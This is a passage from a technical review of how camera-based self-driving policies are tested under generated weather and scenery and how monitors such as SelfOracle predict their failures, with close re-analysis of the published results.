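With instruction-editing, the average reconstruction error ranged from 0.074 in the closest group to 0.218 in the most distant. The range was 0.067 to 0.078 with inpainting and 0.070 to 0.082 with refinement. An "out-of-distribution" condition made by inpainting is therefore about as far from the training images as an "in-distribution" condition made by instruction-editing. The labels reflect a condition's rank among those made by the same method, and the widest range of errors is about 13 times the narrowest.

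This matters whenever someone adds up or compares results across techniques. For example, the Epoch network's 127 failures in the three most distant conditions are a total across one technique that moved the images a long way and two that barely moved them.

Epoch's failure count varied even between conditions with similar reconstruction errors. Epoch failed 14 times in instruction-editing's closest conditions (average error about 0.074), 33 times in inpainting's most distant ones (about 0.078) and 14 times in refinement's most distant ones (about 0.082). Each condition was run only once, so chance may account for part of the difference, but the inpainted scenes seem to have been harder for Epoch in some way that reconstruction error did not measure.

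Instruction-editing had the largest distances and, for most of the policies, the most failures. Baresi and colleagues suggest that distance may explain the failures, but so may the images, which were the least realistic. Their data can't separate the two explanations, so the result doesn't clearly support the yardstick.

### SelfOracle and the prediction of crashes

*MarMot* (2023), a study of another way to monitor driving policies, explains why reconstruction error might predict failure. An image with a high error may lie outside the training distribution, and the policy may be unreliable on such an image, though neither step is guaranteed.

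Stocco and Calzana tested the two steps together most directly, with a monitor they built called SelfOracle. They used the Udacity simulator and three of the four policies that Baresi and colleagues later tested. SelfOracle rebuilds each camera image with an autoencoder and averages the error over the most recent images, so one odd frame has little influence. It raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving and took the value that only a chosen share of those errors, such as 5%, should exceed.

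SelfOracle was tested in 72 simulations on three tracks, some in normal conditions and others with darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew and faded over 60 seconds. For each crash or departure from the road, the evaluation used a window of about three seconds from the recording, ending more than four seconds before the failure to leave time to intervene. With a VAE and the 5% threshold, SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of 526 windows, or 77%.

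SelfOracle also raised 1,027 alarms in windows that no failure followed, so only 28% of its alarms were right. In normal conditions, it raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate, which doesn't match the detailed results. With the stricter 1% threshold, false alarms in normal conditions fell to 0.2% of windows, but SelfOracle caught only 56% of the failures.

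The alarms were almost as good six seconds before a failure as they were closer to it. This surprised Stocco and Calzana, who warn that the tracks may be responsible, because the bad conditions came on smoothly and lasted for some time. If fog stays thick for half a minute, a monitor that only detects fog will sound well before any crash in that fog. SelfOracle may have recognised stretches of bad weather rather than approaching mistakes. That would be a weakness in a warning system for a moving car, but it matters much less for Baresi and colleagues, who only needed to rank whole conditions.

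The choice of autoencoder mattered a lot. A convolutional autoencoder, with its threshold set in the same way, caught 19 of the 526 failures. Its errors still ranked dangerous windows above safe ones fairly well, so the main problem was the placement of the threshold. Reconstruction error seems more reliable for judging which of two conditions is further from the training data than for deciding when a condition is too far from it.

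### Unfamiliar images with a low error

The ranking itself can be wrong. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that some autoencoders can reconstruct an input perfectly even when it is far from all the training data.

An autoencoder can reconstruct an input far from its training data more accurately than one close to it. Suppose that every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3), and that the autoencoder can store only one number for each pair. It can learn to store the average and write it out twice. Given (0.6, 0.4), it returns (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.01. Given (100, 100), which is much further from the training data, it returns (100, 100), with no error.

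The same thing happens with more dimensions. A fully trained linear autoencoder, working on data with a mean of zero, rebuilds an input $a$ as $aVV^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions in which the training data vary most. Take any input of the form $a=cV^{\top}$, which lies entirely along those directions. Because $V^{\top}V$ is the identity matrix,

$$aVV^{\top}=cV^{\top}VV^{\top}=cV^{\top}=a$$

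The error is zero however large $c$ becomes. Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in non-linear networks, including on real images. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, so a road scene can't be a hundred times further out than the training data. But an unfamiliar object with familiar colours and simple shapes might still be easy to rebuild, which would be worrying if the object were the plain side of a lorry standing across the road.

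Related networks can even score unfamiliar kinds of image as a better fit than the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model, including VAEs, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of new images, which is high when an image fits the distribution the model has learned. Photographs of house numbers, which the models had never seen, received higher likelihoods than the animals and vehicles did. For one model, Glow, the average was 2.39 bits per colour value for house numbers and 3.46 for new pictures of animals and vehicles, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

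Likelihood and reconstruction error are different quantities, so this result does not show that the order of the nine conditions is wrong. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes are plausibly the closest to the training data, since the policies trained in a bright simulator. The risk of accepting a wrong order is greater when there is no common-sense order to check it against, as would probably be the case for the 24 or so cities and countries on the original list.

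### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong actions

Suppose that someone did have a perfect measure of novelty. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it would still be the wrong tool for predicting errors. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs for which its output is correct,

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer for input $x$. The scope belongs to one particular model, and another network trained on the same data will have a different one. A measure of distance from the data takes no account of this.

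Guérin and colleagues tested the argument with two image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and count how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. The easiest case for the detector was images of kinds of object the classifier had never learned, since every answer on them was bound to be wrong. Even then, it typically missed more than 7% of all mistakes, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the images were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and it rejected many images that the classifier had got right. For example, one classifier was right on 94% of the original images and still right on 80% of moderately brightened ones.

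The argument also applies to driving, although driving is much more complex than classifying a picture, and a slightly wrong steering angle may do no harm or may start a drift out of the lane. The nine conditions have the same labels for all four lane-keeping policies because the VAE's score depends only on the images. A policy that has learned to ignore the scenery and one that uses a row of trees to find the bend get the same distance for "desert", though the second is far more likely to fail there. A distance measure also can't find the gaps that Hodge and colleagues describe, where training has failed on something that the data contain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies Guérin and colleagues' distinction to aircraft that land by camera, and treats detecting model errors as the more direct problem.

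Recent measurements on driving systems support the same conclusion. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the matched lanes were off by more than half a metre on average, and tested how well different scores identified the failures among 4,439 frames. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

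| Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the network's internal representation | 0.636 to 0.729 |
| Internal representation, with training on past errors | 0.753 to 0.780 |
| The lanes that the network drew, with training on past errors | 0.809 to 0.825 |

Novelty helped somewhat to predict failure, but a monitor trained on past errors did better with the same kind of internal data. The best monitor used features of the lanes, including their curvature, their width and the network's confidence in them, and needed no access to the network's internals. Adding internal data did not clearly improve it. Advani and colleagues got a similar result with a planning network named VAD, where the car's motion, the route command and the planned path predicted large planning errors better (0.924) than the internal representation did (0.868).

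These figures come from open-loop tests on recorded frames, and the novelty score is a density estimate on internal features instead of a reconstruction error on pixels. Novelty is probably least useful here because the test and training frames came from the same data sets, and it might do better when conditions differ as much as noon and midnight. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the learned approach in closed-loop simulation, with monitors that learn from a planner's outputs which plans are likely to end in a collision, and then trigger the brakes.

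This kind of monitor has to learn from past errors. Reconstruction error needs only the training images, so developers can use it to choose test conditions before the policy has driven in any of them.

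## What four lane-keeping policies did in the nine conditions

Baresi and colleagues tested four policies that each steer from a single front camera. Three are convolutional networks: DAVE-2 (also called PilotNet), Chauffeur and Epoch. The fourth is a vision transformer. Researchers have used Chauffeur and Epoch in many earlier testing studies. Each policy drove 2,000 simulation steps in each of the nine conditions, once with each of the three image-editing techniques, for 108 runs in total. The cars hit something 81 times and left their lane 519 times, for 600 failures.

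### Failures by group

The published table lists the failures for each policy, technique and group of conditions. Adding them up by policy and group gives the totals below. (The sums here and in the rest of the section are arithmetic on that table.)

| Policy | In-distribution | In-between | Out-of-distribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 6 | 29 | 88 | 123 |
| Chauffeur | 11 | 26 | 92 | 129 |
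| Epoch | 25 | 68 | 127 | 220 |
| Vision transformer | 27 | 45 | 56 | 128 |
| All four | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

Each group contains 36 runs, so the average run had about 1.9 failures in the closest conditions, 4.7 in the in-between ones and 10.1 in the most distant ones. All four policies got worse with each increase in distance, but by very different amounts. From the closest group to the most distant, DAVE-2's failures rose almost fifteenfold, while the transformer's only doubled. Someone who tested only in the closest conditions would have preferred DAVE-2 to the transformer by a wide margin, but the transformer failed less often in the most distant ones.

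The policies failed 69 times in the closest conditions, but redrawing a bright simulator scene as "sunny" hardly changes the conditions, so failures there may come from the redrawing itself. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the absolute counts. The table also pools the three conditions in each group, so it doesn't show whether night, for instance, was much harder than forest.

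The 600 failures are also not independent, because a run continues after a failure, and a policy that misreads a redrawn scene will probably misread it again a few seconds later. Epoch, for example, had 80 failures in three runs.

### How much one technique contributes

Instruction-editing, which lets the generator alter the whole image, accounts for 411 of the 600 failures but only a third of the runs. Separating it from the other two techniques changes the picture considerably. Each entry below gives the failures in the in-distribution, in-between and out-of-distribution groups, in that order:

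| Policy | Instruction-editing | Inpainting, with and without refinement |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 4, 29, 74 | 2, 0, 14 |
| Chauffeur | 7, 23, 74 | 4, 3, 18 |
| Epoch | 14, 57, 80 | 11, 11, 47 |
| Vision transformer | 10, 15, 24 | 17, 30, 32 |
| All four | 35, 124, 252 | 34, 44, 111 |

With instruction-editing left out, the average run had 1.4 failures in the closest conditions, 1.8 in the in-between conditions and 4.6 in the most distant, which is still about three times as many as in the closest. The small rise from the closest to the in-between conditions comes entirely from the transformer. The three convolutional networks together had 17 failures in the closest conditions and 14 in the in-between ones, so for them a desert or an autumn scene made by inpainting was no harder than a sunny one.

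The transformer's apparent resilience also depends on the technique. It failed 24 times in the most distant instruction-edited scenes, while each of the other policies failed at least 74 times. But with the other two techniques, it failed 32 times in the most distant conditions, more often than DAVE-2 or Chauffeur. These results are weak support for the general advantage that Mallak and Maalouf found for a transformer.

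Failures rose from the closest group to the middle group and again to the most distant group in only seven of the twelve combinations of policy and technique. DAVE-2 with inpainting went from 2 failures to 0 to 10, and the transformer with inpainting went from 7 to 16 to 10. All twelve combinations had more failures in the most distant group than in the closest one, although the transformer with inpainting had only three more. With one run per condition, small reversals could easily be chance. The difference between the closest and most distant groups seems fairly reliable, but the middle group's rank seems much less so.

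### Distance or unrealistic images?

The policies' many failures on instruction-edited images could come from the images' distance or from their poor realism. People judged realism by rating 18 images from each technique on a scale from 1 to 5. An odd-looking image might mislead a policy in a way that a real desert would not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls a simulated failure that does not occur in reality a false alarm, because engineers then look for a defect that the driving system doesn't have.

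Comparing the techniques with each other helps to weigh the two explanations. Each row below adds up the failures of all four policies over 12 runs, and the rows run from the lowest reconstruction error to the highest:

| Technique and group | Average reconstruction error | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, in-distribution | 0.067 | 12 |
| Refinement, in-distribution | 0.070 | 22 |
| Instruction-editing, in-distribution | 0.074 | 35 |
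| Inpainting, out-of-distribution | 0.078 | 61 |
| Refinement, out-of-distribution | 0.082 | 50 |
| Instruction-editing, out-of-distribution | 0.218 | 252 |

Instruction-editing produced 35 failures in its closest conditions, fewer than either of the more realistic techniques produced in their most distant conditions. If poor realism were the main cause, instruction-editing should have produced many failures even in its closest conditions. Failures also rise with reconstruction error, except for one swapped pair. This relation is more consistent than for Epoch alone, and it suggests that distance caused more of the failures than poor realism did.

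The evidence is still thin, because there are only six averages and some differ by just 0.004. The realism ratings are also averages for each technique, so they don't show whether an instruction-edited dust storm looked much less natural than an instruction-edited summer afternoon. If it did, realism got worse as distance grew, and the table can't separate their effects. People rated the diffusion models' images, but the policies drove on imitations produced by the smaller CycleGAN networks, which nobody seems to have rated.

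These four policies learned to drive from simulator images, so a photograph of a real road would be unfamiliar to them, however realistic it is. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained on real roads, to which simulator images are unfamiliar. The policy was a DAVE-2 network that steered a real Volkswagen along a 450-metre residential street in Munich. They rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator and gave the policy either CARLA's own images or images rendered from the original recordings by Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs.

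The policy completed all three of its real drives. With CARLA's images it failed all three times, after 20% to 23% of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a parked car once. With the rendered images it completed all three runs. The simulated street and the car's physics were the same with both sets of images, so CARLA's images caused the failures. These failures were false alarms in the survey's sense, since the policy could drive the actual street.

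This makes it plausible that some of the 600 failures would disappear on a real road with the same weather and scenery. It does not establish their cause, because for Jannussi and colleagues' policy the realistic images were also the familiar ones. The experiment covered one street, with three runs per version, and the rendered images were an imperfect substitute. With them, 67% of the car's positions were outside the corridor of the real drives, by about half a metre on average.

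### Where the cars failed

To check whether a few difficult bends caused most of the failures, Baresi and colleagues measured failure track coverage, the percentage of the track's 40 sectors in which a policy fails at least once.

In the most distant instruction-editing conditions, Epoch failed in 35 of the 40 sectors (87.5%), DAVE-2 in 82.5%, Chauffeur in 70% and the transformer in 45%. In the Udacity simulator's own weather and lighting, Epoch had failed in only four sectors. It therefore failed in at least 31 sectors that it had previously driven without trouble, which hard bends alone can't explain.

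Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of sectors, which suggests that each one pools the three runs in a group. A sector counts as a failure even if the policy failed there only in the forest and drove through it safely at night. The figure therefore does not mean that the car failed in 35 sectors on a single drive.

With the other two techniques, failures were more local. Epoch with inpainting reached 52.5% in the most distant conditions, but no other combination exceeded 25%. Difficult bends may well matter in those cases. Unfamiliar scenery could make the steering slightly less accurate everywhere, and the car would leave its lane only where the track left little room for error. With refinement, the transformer's failures rose from 14 in the in-between group to 22 in the most distant one, while the number of sectors where it failed fell from ten to nine, so the additional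 failures were evidently repeats in a few places.

### How the cars drove between failures

Two other measures describe the quality of the driving. Relative cross-track error is the car's average distance from the lane centre in a test condition, divided by the same average in normal conditions. Relative steering jerk compares how quickly the steering angle changes in test and normal conditions. Baresi and colleagues define it as a difference, but their values and discussion only make sense if it is a ratio, where values below 1 mean smoother steering than normal.

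Neither measure corresponds closely to the number of failures, since an average over a whole run can obscure a short, serious departure. With instruction-editing, Epoch's failures rose from 14 to 57 to 80 across the three groups, while its relative cross-track error barely changed (2.24, 2.28 and 2.18). DAVE-2 with refinement stayed slightly closer to the centre than normal on average in the most distant conditions (0.96) but still left its lane four times.

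Steering jerk is harder to interpret. With instruction-editing, Epoch's jerk fell from 0.67 to 0.52 to 0.41, so its steering became smoother as its failures increased, while the transformer's jerk rose from 1.30 to 2.45 to 3.40. Baresi and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks respond more steadily because they focus on local features of the image, whereas a transformer combines information from the whole image and so reacts more strongly to unfamiliar scenery.

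That may be right, but smooth steering can also mean that a policy has stopped responding to the road. A network that always steers straight ahead has no jerk and leaves the track at the first bend. The transformer's jerk fell to 1.02 with refinement in the most distant group, where it had 22 failures. Jerky steering is not always dangerous, either. DAVE-2 with refinement had a relative jerk of 2.37 in the closest conditions, yet it stayed nearer the centre than usual and never failed. The comparison also rests on only one transformer and three convolutional networks, which probably differ in more than how they process images.

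### Twenty times more failures

According to the study's abstract, the redrawn conditions revealed 20 times more failures than the conditions built into the simulator, which include different times of day, rain, snow and fog. The four policies failed 31 times in the built-in conditions: 7 times for DAVE-2, 11 for Chauffeur, 5 for Epoch and 8 for the transformer. The 600 failures in the redrawn conditions are 19.4 times as many.

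The comparison does not adjust for the number of runs. If each policy drove once in each of five built-in conditions, there would have been 20 runs with about 1.6 failures each, compared with 5.6 per run in the redrawn conditions. The redrawn conditions would then have produced about three and a half times as many failures per run, and the rest of the factor of 20 would come from the larger number of runs. On the same assumption, the closest redrawn group, with 1.9 failures per run, would have been only slightly harder than the built-in conditions.

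Driving more is admittedly part of the purpose, since the simulator has no desert or dust storm and a method that can produce them makes new tests possible. Track coverage supports this claim better than the ratio does. In the built-in conditions, no policy failed in more than 17.5% of the sectors, so a tester who relied on those conditions would have had no reason to suspect most of the track.

### A policy for city driving

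Lane-keeping on an empty track is a simple task, so Baresi and colleagues also tested InterFuser, a policy for city traffic that was among the best on CARLA's public leaderboard. InterFuser uses images from three cameras and measurements from a laser scanner to control steering, throttle and braking. It drove ten scenarios in one of CARLA's standard towns, first with the original camera images and then with the cameras' views redrawn to show the same nine conditions.

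Because city driving requires a policy to recognise more than the road, the generator also had to leave pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights in place. The automatic check compared each of these classes separately. The laser measurements stayed unchanged.

| | Original images | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 84.26 | 69.70 |
| Route completed | 84.26% | 77.56% |
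| Red lights run | 0 | 25 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0 | 3 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0 | 0 |

These are Baresi and colleagues' averages and counts over all scenarios and conditions. The numbers of runs are probably unequal here too. If each of the ten scenarios ran once per condition, there were 90 redrawn runs and ten original ones. The driving scores are consistent with this. Under Bench2Drive's penalties, 25 red lights and three collisions spread over 90 runs would lower the average score by about 10%, which is the gap between 77.56 and 69.70.

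At that rate, ten runs would contain 2.8 red-light infractions on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 6% if infractions occur independently. The chance of seeing no collisions would be about 72%. So the redrawing probably made InterFuser run red lights, but the difference between three collisions and none is no evidence that it made collisions more likely.

Image alteration by the CycleGAN may explain the large share of red-light violations. A traffic light has the same outline whether it is red or green, so the CycleGAN could fade a red light or change its colour without failing the automatic check, just as it could fade a lane line. InterFuser would then have responded correctly to a light that was wrong in the image. The policy gets the colour of a light only from the cameras. It also detects vehicles through the laser measurements, which nobody altered, and this could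 be why there were so few collisions.

The test with InterFuser shows that the method can run with a more complex policy, but it adds little about distance from the training conditions. Baresi and colleagues report a single average over all nine conditions, and they ranked those conditions using the images on which the lane-keeping policies had trained. InterFuser trained on other images, so the order might be different for it.

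### Training on the redrawn images

Baresi and colleagues then trained the lane-keeping policies for up to 50 more passes through a mixture of the original and redrawn images. In the simulator's built-in conditions, the retrained policies had 35.2% fewer failures on average, and up to 81.7% fewer in fog. This suggests that part of the weakness came from the training data rather than a limit of the networks.

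The size of the improvement is hard to judge. The policies originally had only 31 failures in the built-in conditions, so a cut of about a third means roughly 11 fewer. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of failures out of 31, and both are presumably averages of separate percentages, in which a policy with few failures can have a large effect. Baresi and colleagues also report no comparison with policies that trained for longer on the original images alone, which might have improved as well. Fog was one of the 52 conditions they had generated, and a dust storm looks somewhat like it. If the new training data included such images, fog was no longer unfamiliar, and the largest improvement is weak evidence about conditions still absent from the data.

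No other research group seems to have repeated the nine-condition experiment so far, although its code and data are available. ICSE 2025, the software engineering conference that included the study in its programme, awarded them badges for being available, functional and reusable. The closest follow-ups come from groups that include Andrea Stocco, a member of the original team.

Several papers make simpler changes to the image, such as adding blur, noise or artificial raindrops. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) introduced a software library that applies such changes in the Udacity simulator and in a simulator for small model cars. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) combines the library with automatically generated roads, so testers can vary the road and the image together.

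Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the library on a real car. A network based on DAVE-2 steered the car at 20 km/h along a public street while a computer altered the car's camera images in real time. They had already measured how much each alteration changed the network's steering in an open-loop test on recorded images.

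The open-loop results predicted the drives poorly. On the recorded images, pixelation had a very small average effect, with a mean squared error of 0.10, but at its highest strength the car steered too sharply and failed after 72% of the route. Artificial raindrops had eight times the average error, yet the car completed the route even at their highest strength. A low average error can include brief, violent steering commands, so an open-loop test of the nine conditions could well have ranked them differently from the drives.

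Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained their network with one altered copy of each training image. They then drove the original and retrained networks three times in each of five conditions: mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare, wet asphalt and heavy cloud. They report that the retrained network coped better with rain, glare and sensor faults and drove as well as before in normal conditions. This is better evidence for retraining than the simulator result, because the test used real disturbances instead of generated ones. But the training data came from 150 drives along the same street, so the test did not show how the network would drive on an unfamiliar road.

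## Changing one, two or three conditions at once

Reconstruction error measures how far a scene is from the training data but doesn't explain why. A dark scene and a scene full of leaves can have the same error. Mallak and Maalouf counted how many conditions had changed, which is a cruder measure but easier to interpret.

They describe each driving environment by five factors: scene (country or town), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and other road users (cars or animals). The distance between a training environment $e$ and a test environment $e'$ is the number of factors on which they differ,

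$$k=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[e_i\neq e'_i]$$

where the term for each factor is 1 if the two environments differ and 0 if they match. Take a policy trained on country roads in summer, in dry weather, by day, among cars. The same kind of road at night is one change away. A town at night is two changes away, and a town at night with animals instead of cars is three.

### Recorded roads that respond to steering

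The test drives took place in VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real roads. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how, at each step, the simulator moves the car according to the policy's steering, finds the recorded frame taken closest to the car's new position, projects that frame into three dimensions, and redraws it from the new viewpoint. This works only near the recorded drive, so the car can drift within its lane but can't take a different turning.

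VISTA's images come from photographs, so unrealistic images are less of a problem than in the nine-condition experiment. But a daytime recording cannot be changed to show another condition, so each condition needs its own drive. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by an overlapping team, used about two hours of driving under various conditions. Baresi and colleagues could show the same bend as a desert and as a forest, whereas in VISTA the dry town and the wet town being compared may also have different streets.

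Each policy drove 100 episodes per condition, each lasting at most 200 steps. Many of the published success rates have decimals, such as 60.6%, so they can't be counts of successes in 100 episodes. They may be averages over several sets of episodes, or the average share of the 200 steps that the car completed. In the second case, a car that always crashed after five seconds would score 75%.

### The fifteen test conditions

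The five factors allow 96 environments, and the main published table lists 16 of them. The results below are for the best policy, a transformer that receives image features from BLIP-2, a large network pretrained on images and text. It trained in only one of the 16 environments, country-summer-dry-day-cars, and scored 100% there.

| Changes | Success in each condition |
|---|---|
| One | Town 60.6%, night 92.1%, autumn 96.6%, animals 97.3%, spring 98.2% |
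| Two | Town and animals 63.6%, town and rain 80.7%, town and night 84.8%, night and animals 86.2%, winter and snow 99.1%, autumn and animals 99.2%, spring and animals 99.3% |
| Three | Town, rain and animals 84.8%; town, night and animals 86.0%; winter, snow and animals 98.7% |

The averages are 89.0% for one change, 87.6% for two and 89.8% for three. Mallak and Maalouf take the rise from two changes to three as a sign that some combinations partly cancel out, but it has a simpler explanation. The hardest place for this policy was a town in dry daylight, which appears once among the single changes and once among the double ones. It can't appear among the triple changes, because every town in that row also has rain or darkness. Without those two conditions, the averages are 96.1%, 91.6% and 89.8%, a steady decline. (These averages and the other sums in this section are arithmetic on the published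 figures.)

The other policies trained in the same environment declined as follows:

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All 15 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| Transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
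| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |

A fully connected network, the simplest design, averaged 36.9%. The convolutional network's average fell by 59 points to 41% at the first change and barely fell afterwards. This could mean that one change is enough to break the policy, or equally well that the policy handled a few conditions and failed in several others. Distinguishing the two requires a table like the first one, with every condition listed.

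The percentages also apply to drives of less than seven seconds. If failures were independent, a policy with an 88.5% chance of completing each drive would complete a full minute about a third of the time.

### Which single change hurts most

Averaged over policies, moving from country to town lowered success by 31.2%, and moving from day to night lowered it by 31.0%. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10.3%, and moderate rain by 6.9%. Changing the season from summer to autumn lowered it by 9.6%, and from summer to spring by 15.2%.

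Towns and darkness were not equally hard for individual policies, even though both figures are 31%. The BLIP-2 policy lost 39 points in town and 8 at night. For policies without pretrained features, darkness was probably harder than towns, judging by the earlier study. Wang and colleagues gave each drive about 20 seconds and scored the share of that time before the first failure. Their policy without pretrained features scored 0.55 in town and 0.30 at night, compared with 1.00 in its training conditions. In both tests, the type of car on the road also differed from training.

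The figure for rain is not comparable with the others. All the rainy conditions in the main table are in towns, so a policy trained only on country roads can't be tested with rain as the only change. One policy in the table could be, because its three training environments included a dry town. It used BLIP-2 features and scored 93.1% in the same kind of town in the rain. A drop of 6.9% fits that result almost exactly. The estimate for rain therefore seems to come from one of the strongest policies, while weaker policies raise the estimates for town and night. Rain may still be fairly harmless, but the study can't show that it is less harmful than darkness for the same policy.

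### Why the effects do not add up

Testing in a town at night caused an average loss of 28.6%, slightly less than either change caused alone. If the two effects had added up, the loss would have been about 62%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again at night, which would help a policy that has trouble in the dark.

That explanation is plausible for night, but it can't explain why the BLIP-2 policy also did better in a wet town (80.7%) than in a dry one (60.6%). In the same simulator, Wang and colleagues also found higher scores in the wet town than in the dry one, 0.69 against 0.55 for their policy without pretrained features and 0.81 against 0.62 for their own method. Rain rarely makes a street easier to drive, so perhaps the dry daytime recordings happened to contain narrower streets, more parked cars or sharper bends. If so, the partial cancelling is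 at least partly due to the recordings. Testing the street-lighting explanation would require comparing the same street by day and at night.

Mallak and Maalouf report the opposite effect when the season and the time of day change together. The loss was 81.0% from a spring day to a summer night and 68.8% from an autumn day to a summer night. Adding animals as a third change made little difference (82.6% from spring), while adding a town reduced the loss (72.9%).

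These losses are large, but they come from different policies. All the night conditions in the main table are in summer, so a policy trained in summer never faced a new season and darkness together. The combined figures must come from policies trained in spring or autumn. The policies that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from five recorded drives and one, respectively, and apparently had no pretrained features. The mild result for towns at night is an average that includes much stronger policies.

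Showing that season and darkness reinforce each other would require the same policy's loss under each change separately, and the table has no results for spring nights. Darkness alone might account for most of the loss, since the policy without pretrained features in Wang and colleagues' study lost 70% at night with the season unchanged, not far from 81%. The effects clearly aren't additive, but the evidence that season and time of day are an especially bad combination is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

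### What pretrained image features contribute

DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large networks trained on huge collections of images, which were paired with text for CLIP and BLIP-2. Mallak and Maalouf kept these networks frozen, so training on driving data did not change them. Each network turned small patches of the camera image into lists of numbers, and a compact transformer learned to drive from those lists. This raised average success from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%.

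In the earlier study, such features helped more in snow and darkness than in town. The policy without pretrained features scored 0.14 in winter with snow and 0.30 at night, while Wang and colleagues' method with BLIP-2 features scored 0.96 and 0.89. In town, the scores were 0.55 and 0.62, although another method in the comparison reached 0.77. Snow and darkness mainly change how a road looks. A town also has a different layout and more to avoid, and a policy can recognise what is in the image without choosing the right action.

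A snowy road is out-of-distribution for the driving recordings, but the pretrained network was very likely trained on many pictures of snow. A high score with three conditions changed therefore doesn't show that a policy can handle scenes that are new to every part of it.

The DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 features are slow to compute. The plain transformer needed about 17 milliseconds per decision. DINO took about 2.4 times as long and CLIP about 4 times, while BLIP-2 needed 2,355 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, so only the plain transformer is fast enough to process every image. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 33 metres while the BLIP-2 policy computes one action. The Udacity simulator waited for each action, so these delays did not lower the success rate.

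Much of the delay comes from feature extraction, which reruns part of the network for every image patch. In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) reduced this delay by computing features for only a random selection of patches in each frame. Neighbouring patches carry much of the same information. In 10,000 frames, 17 of 64 statistical components accounted for 90% of the variation. Dropping patches made the system 2.4 times faster and improved driving in unfamiliar conditions by 6.2% on average. Their explanation is that a policy can't come to depend on a particular patch if that patch is often missing. The best policy also drove a real car on a park road and in a parking garage without further tuning. But at 2.4 times the speed, a decision that took 2,355 milliseconds would still take almost a second.

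### Sixteen frames instead of one

Mallak and Maalouf gave two policies 16 frames covering about a second, which show motion that a single image can't. The transformer's average fell from 57.2% with a single frame to 49.2% with 16. A convolutional network with a recurrent part, which carries information from frame to frame, reached 47.0%. This was better than the ordinary convolutional network's 40.4% but worse than the single-frame transformer.

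After one change of conditions, the multi-frame transformer's score fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%, while the single-frame version's fell from 100% to 63.3%. The study describes the multi-frame policies as more resilient to this first change, but the multi-frame transformer was already failing often in its training conditions.

Amini and colleagues had found a similar problem with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. When a car turns, the scene moves across the camera, so a policy can estimate the current steering from that movement and continue it. This works well on recordings but fails once the policy has to steer. They made the simulated car take random actions during training, which broke the link between the movement in the image and the correct steering. On a real test track, this reduced human interventions from 18.0 to 6.5 per trial. A sequence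 of 16 ordinary frames allows the same shortcut. Mallak and Maalouf did not test whether it caused their result, so the comparison doesn't show that a history of images is useless for driving.

### More drives or different drives

According to the study's abstract, increasing the training data from 5 recorded drives to 14 improved average success by 11.8 points. The comparison mixes two changes, because the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. Mallak and Maalouf also trained the plain transformer on other sets:

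| Training data | Average success in other conditions |
|---|---|
| 14 drives, summer | 57.2% |
| 5 drives, summer | 52.4% |
| 1 drive, autumn | 51.5% |
| 5 drives, winter with snow | 50.9% |
| 5 drives, spring | 45.4% |

With the season held constant, nine additional drives raised success by 4.8 points. With five drives, the choice between spring and summer made a difference of 7.0 points. The additional summer drives did not improve success after one change (63.3% compared with 65.5%), but they raised it from 36.3% to 49.4% after three changes. More data of the same kind seems to have helped most in the conditions furthest from training, although this result rests on two training runs and only three test conditions at that distance.

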